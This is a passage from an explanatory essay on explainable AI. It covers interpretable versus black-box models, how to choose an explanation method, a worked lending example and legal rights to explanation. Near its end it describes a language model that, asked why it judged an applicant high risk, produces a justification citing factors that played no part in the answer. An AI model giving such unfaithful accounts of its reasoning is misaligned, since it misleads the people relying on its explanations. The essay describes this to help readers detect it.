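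This premise holds for explanations that imitate a model, but an explanation that makes a narrower claim about the model can be exactly right. For an applicant without debt, "The lender would have approved you if you had a phone contract" is true of the formula Z × D, although nobody could reconstruct the formula from that statement. Minimal sufficient sets are also exact when software can compute them.

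Rudin objects that narrow explanations often leave out too much. She shows two heatmaps for one photograph, one of the evidence for a Siberian husky and the other of the evidence for a transverse flute. They look essentially the same, so they show which part of the image the network uses but not how it uses it.

### How many accurate models there are

Rudin supports her second premise with the Rashomon set (the many models that predict about equally well), which is also a reason why explanations conflict. She argues that if the data allow a large and varied set of accurate models, at least one of them is probably simple. She presents this as a theory of why simple models often do well, not as an established fact.

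Semenova, Rudin and Parr develop the argument mathematically in *A Study in Rashomon Curves and Volumes* (2019). They define the Rashomon ratio as the share of models in a class that belong to the Rashomon set. Suppose 1% of 100,000 models are accurate, and someone picks 500 at random to represent the simple ones. The chance that none of them is accurate is about 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or 0.7%.

Semenova and colleagues acknowledge that real simple models are not a random sample, so they prove another version of their result. It assumes that every accurate complex model has a simple one close to it and that similar models make similar errors. These assumptions matter as much as the size of the set. Suppose the outcome is 1 when exactly one of two fair coins lands heads, and the data record each coin in ten identical columns. There are 100 perfectly accurate formulas, one for each way to pair a column for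 the first coin with a column for the second. But a points table, which adds up one term per column and compares the total with a threshold, gets at least a quarter of cases wrong. A decision tree that checks one coin and then the other gets every case right, so whether an accurate simple model exists also depends on which kind of simple model the user wants.

Semenova and colleagues also tested five learning algorithms, from logistic regression to gradient-boosted trees, on 38 tabular datasets. On the datasets with the largest Rashomon ratios, the algorithms' training results were within about 5 percentage points of one another. Even these ratios were only around one accurate model in 10³⁹. Because the ratio is hard to estimate, they suggest comparing several different algorithms instead. If these perform about equally well, it is probably worth searching for a simple model that does too.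 A lender might still find a 5-point difference too large, because it would mean 5,000 extra mistakes in 100,000 applications.

### Comparisons of accuracy

Rudin's best-known comparison is between COMPAS, which uses more than 130 pieces of information, and a short list of rules from an algorithm called CORELS. The rules predict an arrest within two years for:

- men aged 18 to 20
- people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences
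- anyone with more than three prior offences

They predict no arrest for everyone else. On data from Broward County, Florida, the two had similar rates of true and false positives. A short form is also less likely to contain clerical mistakes. If each entry has an independent 1% chance of being wrong, about 73% of forms with 130 entries contain a mistake, compared with 3% of forms with three.

This comparison is weak evidence about complex machine learning, because experts designed COMPAS by hand. Rudin says COMPAS would probably be readable if its owner published it. She also cites studies in which standard machine-learning methods predicted reoffending about as accurately as readable models.

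Credit scoring is a better test. In 2018 FICO ran a competition that asked entrants to build a black box and explain it. Rudin reports that readable models performed just as well on the data, and an additive model from her group won a prize. In Han and colleagues' experiments on FICO data, neural networks were also barely more accurate than logistic regression.

Readability can improve accuracy. When Rudin worked on predicting failures in New York City's electrical grid, the algorithms' accuracy differed by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. But interpreting the results helped the team find errors in the data and correct false assumptions, which significantly improved the predictions.

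In *Challenging the Performance-Interpretability Trade-off*, Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues (2024) compared seven kinds of additive model with seven other common kinds on 20 tabular datasets, using 68,500 model runs. They concluded that there is "no strict trade-off" between accuracy and interpretability on tabular data, which still allows for some loss of accuracy on particular datasets.

*Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026) notes that additive models do worse when the outcome depends mostly on interactions among several features. It also notes that gradient-boosted trees generally beat deep neural networks on tabular data, so a simple model that matches a neural network may not match the best black box.

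*XNNTab* (2025) compares its model with stronger competitors. The model, also called XNNTab, is a neural network that uses a sparse autoencoder to make its internal features readable. The paper reports that XNNTab matched XGBoost, a popular program for boosted trees, on two datasets and did slightly worse on another. It did worse than TabR, a deep network for tabular data, on two datasets, although the TabR results came from earlier work that trained its models differently.

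These results only partly support Rudin's premise. XNNTab, which is presented as readable, came close to strong black boxes, but it also beat the more familiar readable models on nearly every dataset, so using one of those would have been somewhat less accurate. XNNTab is also only as readable as the features its autoencoder finds.

A lender that decides to use a readable model still has to choose one. Billa, Orlandi and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, tested 16 interpretable methods on 216 tabular datasets. Explainable boosting machines, which are additive models, and symbolic regression, which searches for a formula, were best at predicting numbers. No method was consistently best for yes-or-no predictions. Methods that explicitly keep the model small took much longer to train. The benchmark didn't include black boxes, so it doesn't measure how much accuracy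 is lost by using a readable model.

### Two opposite mistakes

One mistake is to assume that greater accuracy always requires a less readable model. DARPA, the US defence research agency, illustrated this idea with a chart in its 2016 announcement of an explainable AI programme. Rudin points out that the chart's axes have no units and that it is not based on data. The survey *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2019) warns that complex models are not necessarily more accurate, but it includes a similar chart, which it calls tentative.

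It would also be wrong to say that readability never costs anything. To find a small, accurate model, Rudin minimises

share of training cases misclassified + λ × size of the model

where λ is the accuracy she would give up to make the model one rule shorter. With λ = 0.01, the algorithm adds a rule only if the rule removes at least 1 percentage point of training error. Her own method therefore allows for a trade-off, and her claim is that on many real tasks it is very small. She suggests requiring organisations that introduce black boxes to report how accurate readable models are on the same task, which would show whether the difference is worth it. She also considers a stricter rule, which would ban a black box from certain high-stakes decisions if an equally accurate readable model exists.

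A linear model or decision tree with hundreds or thousands of variables is hard to read, so it is also a mistake to think that models divide cleanly into readable ones and black boxes. Biecek and Samek write that real applications often have that many variables, and that as few as ten parameters make a model difficult to analyse. They don't cite measurements for the figure of ten, but Rudin gives a similar one, saying that people can handle about seven things at once.

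Rudin describes readability as a spectrum and says each field needs its own definition of it. Biecek and Samek's objection therefore applies less to her than to people who call every linear model or tree interpretable. That label can be used very loosely. For example, Billa and colleagues' 16 interpretable methods include k-nearest neighbours, which bases its prediction for an applicant on the most similar past applicants. This procedure is easy to understand, but it doesn't produce a short rule that people can read.

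Biecek and Samek also worry that calling a model transparent creates the illusion that it is correct and free of bias. Z × D is as easy to understand as J × D, but the reader still has to notice that a phone contract is a strange reason to lend money.

One way to deal with size is to build a large model that gives short reasons. Rudin describes a lender whose model rejects anyone who meets at least one of many conditions, such as having four bad past trades. Even if the model has hundreds of conditions, the lender can show a rejected applicant just one that applies, since one is sufficient for rejection, but an engineer checking the model would still have to read them all.

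### Superfluous conditions in a decision tree

Marques-Silva argues that even a small decision tree needs explaining. A lender might use a tree that tests A, then B, and then C only if A = 1 and B = 0. The lender approves every applicant with B = 1. When B = 0, it approves only those with A = 1 and C = 1. The table compares the conditions on each path with a minimal sufficient set.

| Conditions on the path | Decision | Conditions that are enough |
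|---|---|---|
| A = 0, B = 0 | Reject | A = 0, B = 0 |
| A = 0, B = 1 | Approve | B = 1 |
| A = 1, B = 1 | Approve | B = 1 |
| A = 1, B = 0, C = 1 | Approve | A = 1, C = 1 |
| A = 1, B = 0, C = 0 | Reject | B = 0, C = 0 |

Under this rule, B = 1 alone guarantees approval, and A = 0 can never help anyone. But an applicant with A = 0 and B = 1 who reads the path could think that A = 0 helped.

Testing B first would fix the path for this applicant, but no tree for this rule can avoid the problem completely. The tree must test B first to give an applicant with only B = 1 a path without superfluous conditions. Every path then includes B, which is superfluous for an applicant with B = 0 who qualifies through A = 1 and C = 1. Marques-Silva reports a proof that very few rules avoid this redundancy. In a published five-feature tree built by an algorithm designed to find optimal trees, he found superfluous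 conditions on six of the eight paths. On the worst paths, they made up 60% of the conditions. Some trees have a path that tests every feature when one would be enough.

Rule lists can have the opposite problem, because the rule that applied may not be a sufficient reason. Suppose a list says "approve if A; otherwise reject if B; otherwise approve". An applicant rejected under the second rule might conclude that B was enough, but the lender would have approved an applicant with both A and B, so the full reason is B without A. The CORELS list avoids this for people it predicts will be arrested, since all its rules predict arrest.

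Marques-Silva accepts that superfluous conditions don't make a path an incorrect explanation, but objects that they draw attention to features that don't matter and can make the path too long to keep in mind. He rejects the reply that this hardly matters in a small tree, arguing that if superfluous features were acceptable, an explanation could list every feature. This argument goes too far, because one extra condition is much less of a burden than fifty. His better point is that a path shows which tests the program ran, but finding out which values were needed for the prediction takes a further calculation. Algorithms can do this calculation efficiently for decision trees, so a readable model makes exact explanations easier to compute even when it doesn't make them unnecessary.

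### Images, language models and models owned by others

Because a short rule about individual pixels would mean nothing to a reader, Rudin instead describes image networks that compare parts of a new photograph with parts of training images, called prototypes, and add up the similarities. One such network identifies a clay-coloured sparrow from its resemblance to prototypes of the bird's head, throat and feathers. Rudin reports that these networks are about as accurate as the black boxes they were based on. The comparisons are part of the network's calculation, not an explanation produced afterwards. However, the network also learns what counts as similar, and a reader can't see why it matched two particular patches.

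Moshkovitz and colleagues, who include Rudin, prefer interpretable models where feasible. But they accept that there is no known interpretable design for language models and other foundation models, which developers train on broad data and adapt to many tasks. Post-hoc methods are often the only tools for understanding these models.

The argument also doesn't help someone dealing with a model already in use. An auditor can recommend that a lender replace its black box, but still has to investigate last year's rejections. If the model is secret, the auditor may not be able to run it. Rudin adds that companies have little reason to replace such models voluntarily, because they can charge for a secret model but would struggle to sell three published rules.

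### What a reader still cannot find in the model

The table assumes that the lender publishes a short formula.

| Question | Can the reader answer it from the formula? |
|---|---|
| Which fields does the model use? | Yes |
| What would the score be if one entry changed? | Yes, by recalculating it |
| Which entries were enough for this decision? | Yes, with some extra logic |
| Does the model wrongly reject one group more often? | No, this needs the applicants' data and outcomes |
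| Would an equally accurate model have decided differently? | No, this needs other models |
| What makes people repay their loans? | No, this needs causal evidence |
| What is the easiest way for this applicant to qualify? | Partly |

Rudin agrees that a model built only for prediction does not show causes, but a published formula still helps with recourse. Rudin criticises counterfactual explanations of black boxes because the smallest change on paper may not be the easiest for the applicant. One person may find it easier to pay off 5,000 of debt, and another to find a job that pays 500 more a week. With the formula, applicants can compare all the options themselves instead of depending on the one the lender chose to show them. But they can't learn from the formula whether they can get the better-paid job, or how taking it would affect their savings and debts.

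## Choosing a method for a given case

An applicant who has been refused usually asks why, without ever having heard of Shapley values or counterfactuals. Somebody still has to work out which explanation method, if any, would answer the question. Vlases and Morrison (2026), in *Addressing the Selection Problem in Explainable AI*, argue that most software leaves this choice to people who can't be relied on to make it well, which they call the selection problem.

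### The selection problem

Vlases and Morrison write a person's uncertainty as ω = (x, y, φ), where x is the input, y is the model's output and φ is the gap in the person's understanding, including the reason for wanting to close it. Out of the set E of available methods, only a subset E*(ω) would close the gap. The selection problem occurs when the chosen method ê is outside that subset:

ê ∉ E*(ω)

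They argue that this will happen often:

1. Methods answer different questions, so only some of them can resolve a given uncertainty.
2. People express uncertainty in ordinary language, but the usual software needs somebody to pick a method, so somebody has to translate.
3. Nobody can assume that users have the skill to translate reliably, so their choices are unreliable.

A developer who builds in a single method chooses for the users. Vlases and Morrison count this as the same problem, because the developer may understand the method without knowing what a particular user wants to find out.

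The third step is the weakest, because people may have a skill even if nobody can safely assume they do. Vlases and Morrison argue that the XAI Question Bank, a list of typical user questions that Liao and colleagues published in 2020, exists because users can't sort their own questions. Sipos and colleagues later found some of its questions hard to tell apart, so sorting may be difficult even with a list. Vlases and Morrison also cite the user failures in Bove and colleagues' typology. But some of those can happen after a good choice of method, as when a reader draws a wrong conclusion from a sound explanation. The earlier survey of 34 researchers and practitioners is more direct evidence, since about half had picked a method because it was easy to use or popular. Vlases and Morrison call for studies of how badly people choose.

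### Letting a language model choose

One proposal is to let people type a question and have a language model pick the explanation method. The preliminary design is for medical images and has four explanation techniques, each run by its own software agent. In "Smart" mode, Gemini 2.5 Flash classifies the question and calls the matching agent. People who already know which technique they want can select it directly.

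Vlases and Morrison report no test of this design. They leave it to future work to compare people who use the router with people who have the same four techniques without it, so there is no evidence yet that routing helps.

In their notation, the right method depends on ω, which includes the person's reason for asking, but the router receives only the words of the question. Two applicants can both ask "Why was I refused?" when one wants to reapply and the other wants to complain about age discrimination. As in the earlier age example, they need different answers, so a router that always chooses the same method for the same words will fail one of them. Vlases and Morrison suggest that the system could ask about the user's goal before routing, which would solve this particular problem.

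Sometimes no available method is right. Vlases and Morrison define an explanation technique as a function of an input and a model, and an economist cannot use such a function to learn what makes people default. In that case the subset E*(ω) is empty, so the router needs to be able to report that none of its methods will answer the question. It also matters who runs the router, since a lender could set it up to answer every suspicious applicant with advice on how to reapply.

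Testing the router's choices would take fairly little effort. Experts could label a few hundred real questions with the methods that would answer them, including "none", and count how often the router's choice matches a label. To find out whether people benefit, researchers would have to randomly assign users to the router or a menu and compare how many in each group reach correct conclusions.

### A procedure for choosing

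People can also do the translation themselves, in this order:

1. Write down the question and the decision that depends on the answer. For a researcher who is simply curious, the decision may be which of two hypotheses to believe.
2. Decide whether the question is about the model, the world or an action. Martens, Shmueli and colleagues (2026), in *Beware of "Explanations" of AI*, contrast "why did the system deny me credit" with "why am I not credit-worthy". The first is about the model and the second about the world. "How can I get credit?" is about an action and usually requires knowledge of both.
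3. Fix the output, the baseline and the range of inputs. The output might be a score or a yes-or-no decision, the baseline might be the average applicant or the average approved one, and the range might be one applicant or everybody.
4. Ask whether reading the model, or running it on altered inputs, would answer the question directly.
5. If not, choose a method that computes the quantity the question asks for.
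6. Test the method on a case with a known answer, such as a copy of the model with a planted fault.
7. Report the answer with its limits, including the settings, the inputs it covers and whether an equally accurate model might give a different answer.

The second step can save the most work. If the question is about the world, no explanation of the model will settle it, and answering it requires other kinds of evidence.

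For the fifth step, *Defining Explainable AI for Requirements Analysis* (Sheh and Monteath, 2018) distinguishes explanations by source, depth and scope. An explanation can come from the process that made the decision or from an outside observer of that process. It is deeper if it covers how training produced the model's behaviour as well as how the model used the input. Its scope can be particular decisions or the model's behaviour more generally. In the paper's example, an image system mistakes a turtle for a weapon. A heatmap might show which part of the picture mattered, but the people in charge would also want to know what in the training data led to the mistake, because that could suggest where the system will make it again.

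Sheh and Monteath argue that compliance checks require explanations drawn from the decision process itself. This requirement makes sense in a dispute about one decision. Such explanations are less useful to an auditor who wants to know how often a model wrongly rejects members of each group, because the auditor finds that rate by counting outcomes.

### One lender and two refused applicants

Suppose the lender from the earlier age example trains a new model on its old loans. The new rule keeps the deduction for age and adds one for reminder letters:

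score = income in thousands − 2 × years of age above 50 − 10 × reminder letters on file

The lender still approves anyone who scores at least 40. The rule contains a data leak, meaning that training used information that isn't available when the model makes a decision. The lender built the training data from customers' current files. These include letters it sent after borrowers started missing payments, and new applicants have no such letters.

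The same applicant, who is 58 and earns 44,000, still scores 28. To calculate attributions, the lender compares each applicant with a typical one who earns 40,000, is under 50, has no letters and scores 40.

If the applicant wants a loan, the suitable method is a counterfactual that includes only changes the applicant can make and accounts for the side effects of those changes. With the applicant's current details, 12,000 more in income would be enough. But if the raise takes a year to get, the applicant will be 59 and the deduction for age will be 18. The applicant will then need an income of 58,000, which is 14,000 more than now, so a raise of 12,000 would lead to another refusal.

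The alternative is the list of attributions, which gives income +4 and age −16. Income is the only entry that this applicant can improve, but the applicant could conclude from the list that income is not the problem and that nothing can be done.

If the same applicant suspects age discrimination, the suitable method is to run the model on the same application with only the age changed. At 50, the score would be 44 and the lender would approve the loan. The lender's own counterfactual, "You would have got the loan with 12,000 more in income", is true, but an applicant who took it as the complete explanation might drop a well-founded complaint.

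Hinns, Goethals and colleagues (2026), in *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations*, studied how easily a lender could do this without being caught. They call an explanation cherry-picked if another available explanation ranks higher on the provider's own criterion. In one of their tests on census data, the provider claims to prefer explanations that change the fewest fields, but secretly avoids any that change sex, relationship or marital status. The explanations for the first 10 people were all consistent with the claim, but 8 of the first 100 were not.

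A provider can also choose its criterion after seeing the candidate explanations. Hinns and colleagues give an example with five valid explanations for a woman who was refused a loan. The one that changes the fewest fields includes her gender, while the one with the smallest overall distance leaves it unchanged, and both criteria are defensible. They conclude that fixing the procedure in advance is a better safeguard than trying to detect cherry-picking later. The lender would commit to its software, random seeds and criterion before seeing the cases. Even then, an auditor couldn't be sure that the lender hadn't tried other procedures first without disclosing them.

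Changing only the applicant's age avoids the argument over which counterfactual to show, because the complaint determines which input to change. The applicant can't run the lender's model, however, so a regulator, court or independent expert would have to do the test. An unchanged decision would not clear the lender, since another field could act as a proxy for age.

### The developer and the auditor

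The lender's developer notices that the model predicts old loans extremely well and new ones badly, and suspects a leak. Permutation importance on the old loans is a good place to start. Shuffling the reminder-letter field will cause a large drop in accuracy. The developer can then confirm the leak by checking when each letter entered the file. A high importance score alone doesn't confirm it, because a legitimate field can be just as important.

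A developer might instead look at explanations for the new applications, since those are the ones going wrong. But every new applicant and the baseline have zero letters, so the attribution for letters is always −10 × (0 − 0) = 0, and the developer would conclude that the model ignores the field. The leak is in how training produced the rule, so finding it requires an explanation with more depth, in Sheh and Monteath's sense.

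Permutation importance can miss a leak if two fields contain the same information. If the files also recorded late fees, the model could rely on both fees and letters, and shuffling only one might barely reduce its performance. The developer can check for this by shuffling related fields together. To test the whole procedure, the developer could add a disguised copy of the outcome to the training data, retrain the model and see whether the procedure detects it.

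To find out whether the model wrongly rejects older people more often, the auditor needs to compare error rates. Suppose that, among past borrowers who repaid, the model would have rejected 20% of those under 50 and 60% of those over 50. That is strong evidence of a difference, and it doesn't depend on any attribution method. The auditor has to score these borrowers on their files as they stood on the day they applied, or the reminder letters will distort the result.

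The comparison also includes only people who got a loan under the earlier policy, because the lender never learns whether those it refused would have repaid. The lender could collect the missing data by approving a small random sample of the applicants it would normally refuse, though it would lose money on some of them.

An auditor short of time might look at a ranking of features by average importance. If 5% of applicants are over 50 and each loses 16 points for their age, the average size of the age contribution across all applicants is 0.05 × 16 = 0.8 points. Income could easily average 10 points. Age would rank low, and the auditor might report that it hardly matters, although it decides the outcome for many older applicants.

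### The economist

An economist wants to know what causes people to default, perhaps to advise a government. This is a question about the world, so it needs an experiment or a causal study with stated assumptions. For example, to find out whether reminder letters prevent defaults, the lender could send them before the due date to a randomly chosen half of its borrowers and compare the default rates of the two halves. The result would apply to people like the lender's borrowers, but not necessarily to those it refuses.

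Although the lender's model already exists and predicts old loans well, its ranking of features doesn't show what causes default. Reminder letters could easily rank as the most important feature on those loans. An economist who read the ranking as a list of causes would conclude that letters make people default, but the lender sends letters because people have missed payments. If the lender stopped sending them on that advice, defaults might rise.

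Fixing the leak would remove this particular mistake, but it would not turn the remaining scores into causal effects.

### Someone asking a language model

Suppose a loan officer gives a language model an application and asks whether the applicant is a good risk. The model answers "high risk", and the officer asks why. The officer's next step should depend on what the explanation is for.

If the officer wants to know whether the answer is right, the application and the lender's records are better evidence than any explanation of the model. If the officer suspects that the applicant's age swayed the answer, the suitable method is to submit the application many times with the real age and many times with a younger one. Repetition matters because a language model can give different answers to the same request. If it answers "high risk" in 70 of 100 runs with the real age and 40 of 100 with the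 younger one, the difference is very unlikely to be due to chance. With only 10 runs for each age, a difference between 7 and 4 "high risk" answers could easily be due to chance.

Most people would ask the model why it gave that answer. The model will generate more text, which may cite a low income that played no part in the decision. If the officer took this text as the model's reason, he or she would be mistaking a justification for an explanation. Sheh and Monteath warn that users may not be able to tell whether an account comes from the decision process or was made up afterwards to fit the decision.

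Reasoning that the model wrote before answering is better evidence, especially if the problem was too hard to solve without it, but it can still omit an influence such as age. Reruns test only the influences that somebody thinks to change. Engineers who can alter the network's internal numbers can investigate further, but a loan officer normally has no such access.

| Who asks | Question | Suitable method | Tempting method | Error it would cause |
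|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applicant who wants a loan | What can I do to qualify? | Counterfactual limited to feasible actions, with side effects | Feature attributions | Believing that a higher income would not help |
| Applicant who suspects discrimination | Did my age affect the decision? | An independent query that changes only age | The lender's own counterfactual | Dropping a well-founded complaint |
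| Developer | Does the model rely on a data leak? | Permutation importance on old loans, then a check of dates | Attributions for new applicants | Believing that the model ignores the leaking field |
| Auditor | Does the model wrongly reject one group more often? | Error rates by group | A ranking by average importance | Reporting that age hardly matters |
| Economist | What causes default? | An experiment or causal study | Importance scores from the lender's model | Treating letters as a cause of default |
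| User of a language model | Did the applicant's age sway the answer? | Repeated runs with only the age changed | Asking the model why | Mistaking a justification for an explanation |

### What the law asks for

The law gives some of these people a right to an explanation, but the duties differ in what the lender has to explain.

The Court of Justice of the European Union's press release *Automated credit assessment* (2025) describes the court's judgment of 27 February 2025 in case C-203/22. An Austrian mobile operator had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. The GDPR, the EU's data protection law, gave the customer a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved", and the courts had to decide what that meant in practice.

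The Court ruled that the company must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that the customer can understand which personal data it used and how. Merely handing over an algorithm does not meet this requirement. The Court suggested that the company might meet it by telling the customer how far different data would have changed the result.

This comes close to requiring both faithfulness and clarity. A sensible reason that played no part in the decision would fail, because the description must cover what the company actually did. Publishing a readable formula could also fail if the customer couldn't follow it. The lender would presumably have to tell the 58-year-old applicant that it used age. Saying "You needed 12,000 more in income" would meet the Court's suggestion about different data, but it wouldn't fully disclose which data the lender used.

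Article 86 of the EU's AI Act gives people a separate right to an explanation. It covers decisions that an organisation bases on output from most of the high-risk systems listed in the Act's Annex III, if the decisions have legal or similarly significant effects and the affected person considers them harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. According to the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86*, which gives the text as amended to 27 July 2026, the person can ask what role the system played in the procedure and what the main elements of the decision were. The article applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide this right. An opinion piece from AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme, argues that it therefore matters only when the GDPR gives no right to an explanation. That might happen when a loan officer makes a genuine decision using a score as one input among several.

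It is doubtful whether anyone can use Article 86 against a lender in October 2026. The Act generally applied from 2 August 2026, and Article 86 is not among the exceptions listed in Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*, an unofficial copy of the amended text. But the Digital Omnibus, an amending regulation of July 2026 available on EUR-Lex, the EU's official law database, postponed Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III to 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems. The law firm Cobalt lists creditworthiness assessment among the systems affected.

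Article 86 is in Chapter IX, so the postponement doesn't cover it directly. But it applies only to high-risk systems, and the rules that classify a system as high-risk are in the postponed sections. The Omnibus also largely exempts systems already in use before the Chapter III date unless their design changes significantly afterwards, although public authorities must comply by August 2030. A lender could argue on either ground that it doesn't yet owe an explanation under Article 86. An applicant could reply that lawmakers would have named the article if they had wanted to delay it. The GDPR duty doesn't depend on who is right.

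In the United States, Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, requires lenders to give refused applicants the specific, main reasons for the refusal. A lender can't simply reply that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score. Lenders usually send up to four reasons.

Which reasons rank as "principal" depends on the baseline. Compared with a typical applicant who earns 40,000, the 58-year-old applicant gets +4 for income and −16 for age, so age is the main reason for the refusal. If the lender instead uses a typical approved borrower under 50 who earns 70,000, income gets 44 − 70 = −26 and age still gets −16, so income becomes the main reason. A lender that wanted to draw attention away from age could choose the second baseline, and both lists of reasons would be correct.

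The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a US regulator, had issued a circular on these notices for lenders that use complex algorithms. The CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance* shows that it withdrew the circular on 12 May 2025, and PYMNTS's *CFPB Halts Enforcement of 67 Guidance Documents Pending Review* also lists a 2023 circular on sample forms for the notices. The National Consumer Law Center (NCLC) notes that the withdrawal notice did not question the documents' content. The bureau withdrew them mainly because it had adopted a policy of not issuing guidance. The regulation remains in place, so lenders that use complex models must still give specific reasons.

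| Duty | What the lender must explain | Position in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, as interpreted in C-203/22 | Which personal data it used and how | In force |
| AI Act, Article 86 | The AI system's role and the main elements of the decision | Formally applicable, but doubtful in practice for lenders |
| US Regulation B | The specific principal reasons for refusing credit | In force, with the guidance on algorithms withdrawn |

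All three duties concern a decision about one person, so none would entitle the applicant to the error rates for older people as a group, which are often better evidence of discrimination.

### When another safeguard is better

An explanation can do harm even when it is accurate. Martens and colleagues imagine a credit card company that tells customers why it flagged a payment, such as a round amount or a transfer from China within ten hours after a purchase in a US shop. Honest customers gain little from this, while fraudsters learn to avoid round amounts and space out their transactions. The company could instead let the customer confirm the payment quickly, have a person review disputed cases, and give the detailed reasons to its supervisor.

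Some explanations only waste money. In another example, the company also explains why it did not flag ordinary payments. At $0.01 per explanation and 100 million payments a day, this would cost $1 million a day for messages that customers don't want.

Privacy can be a reason to change the explanation or limit access to it. Martens and colleagues describe a hospital technician who repeatedly asks a diagnostic system to explain its output for one patient. Each explanation highlights different details, such as age or a genetic marker. By combining these details with public information, the technician works out that the patient is a colleague with a high-risk genetic condition. The hospital could restrict repeated requests or use explanations that apply to a group of people instead of one patient.

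Trade secrets are a weaker reason to withhold an explanation. Martens and colleagues list the risk that an explanation such as "if your income were higher than $3,000" reveals a bank's threshold. But the Court of Justice suggested that the applicant should perhaps receive this kind of information. If a company claims that an explanation would reveal a trade secret, it must give the information to the supervisory authority or court, which decides how much the applicant may see.

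Lenders may also worry that applicants will exploit the explanations they receive. If applicants qualify by earning more, the lender gets better borrowers. If they qualify by signing up for a phone contract they don't need, phone contracts are a poor sign of creditworthiness and the lender should stop using them. Hiding the rule would conceal that flaw. Fraud detection is different because the people most eager to exploit the reasons are criminals, and honest customers can clear up a mistake without being told why they were flagged.

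In other cases, an explanation distracts from better information. Martens and colleagues imagine a judge who rejects a plea agreement because the explanation lists the defendant's unstable job and criminal record as the most important features, even though the model predicts a low risk of reoffending. The judge would have done better with the prediction alone. Experiments have found that explanations can make people follow bad advice as well as good, so a hospital might benefit more from a second reader or a display of the system's confidence than from an explanation.

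Martens and colleagues made up these cases as illustrations and call for research on how often each kind of harm occurs. Until that research exists, an organisation that wants to withhold explanations should have to show why giving them would cause harm in its own case, because it also benefits from decisions that nobody can challenge. The Court's arrangement for trade secrets could be used more widely, so that an independent authority receives the full explanation even when the applicant receives only part of it.
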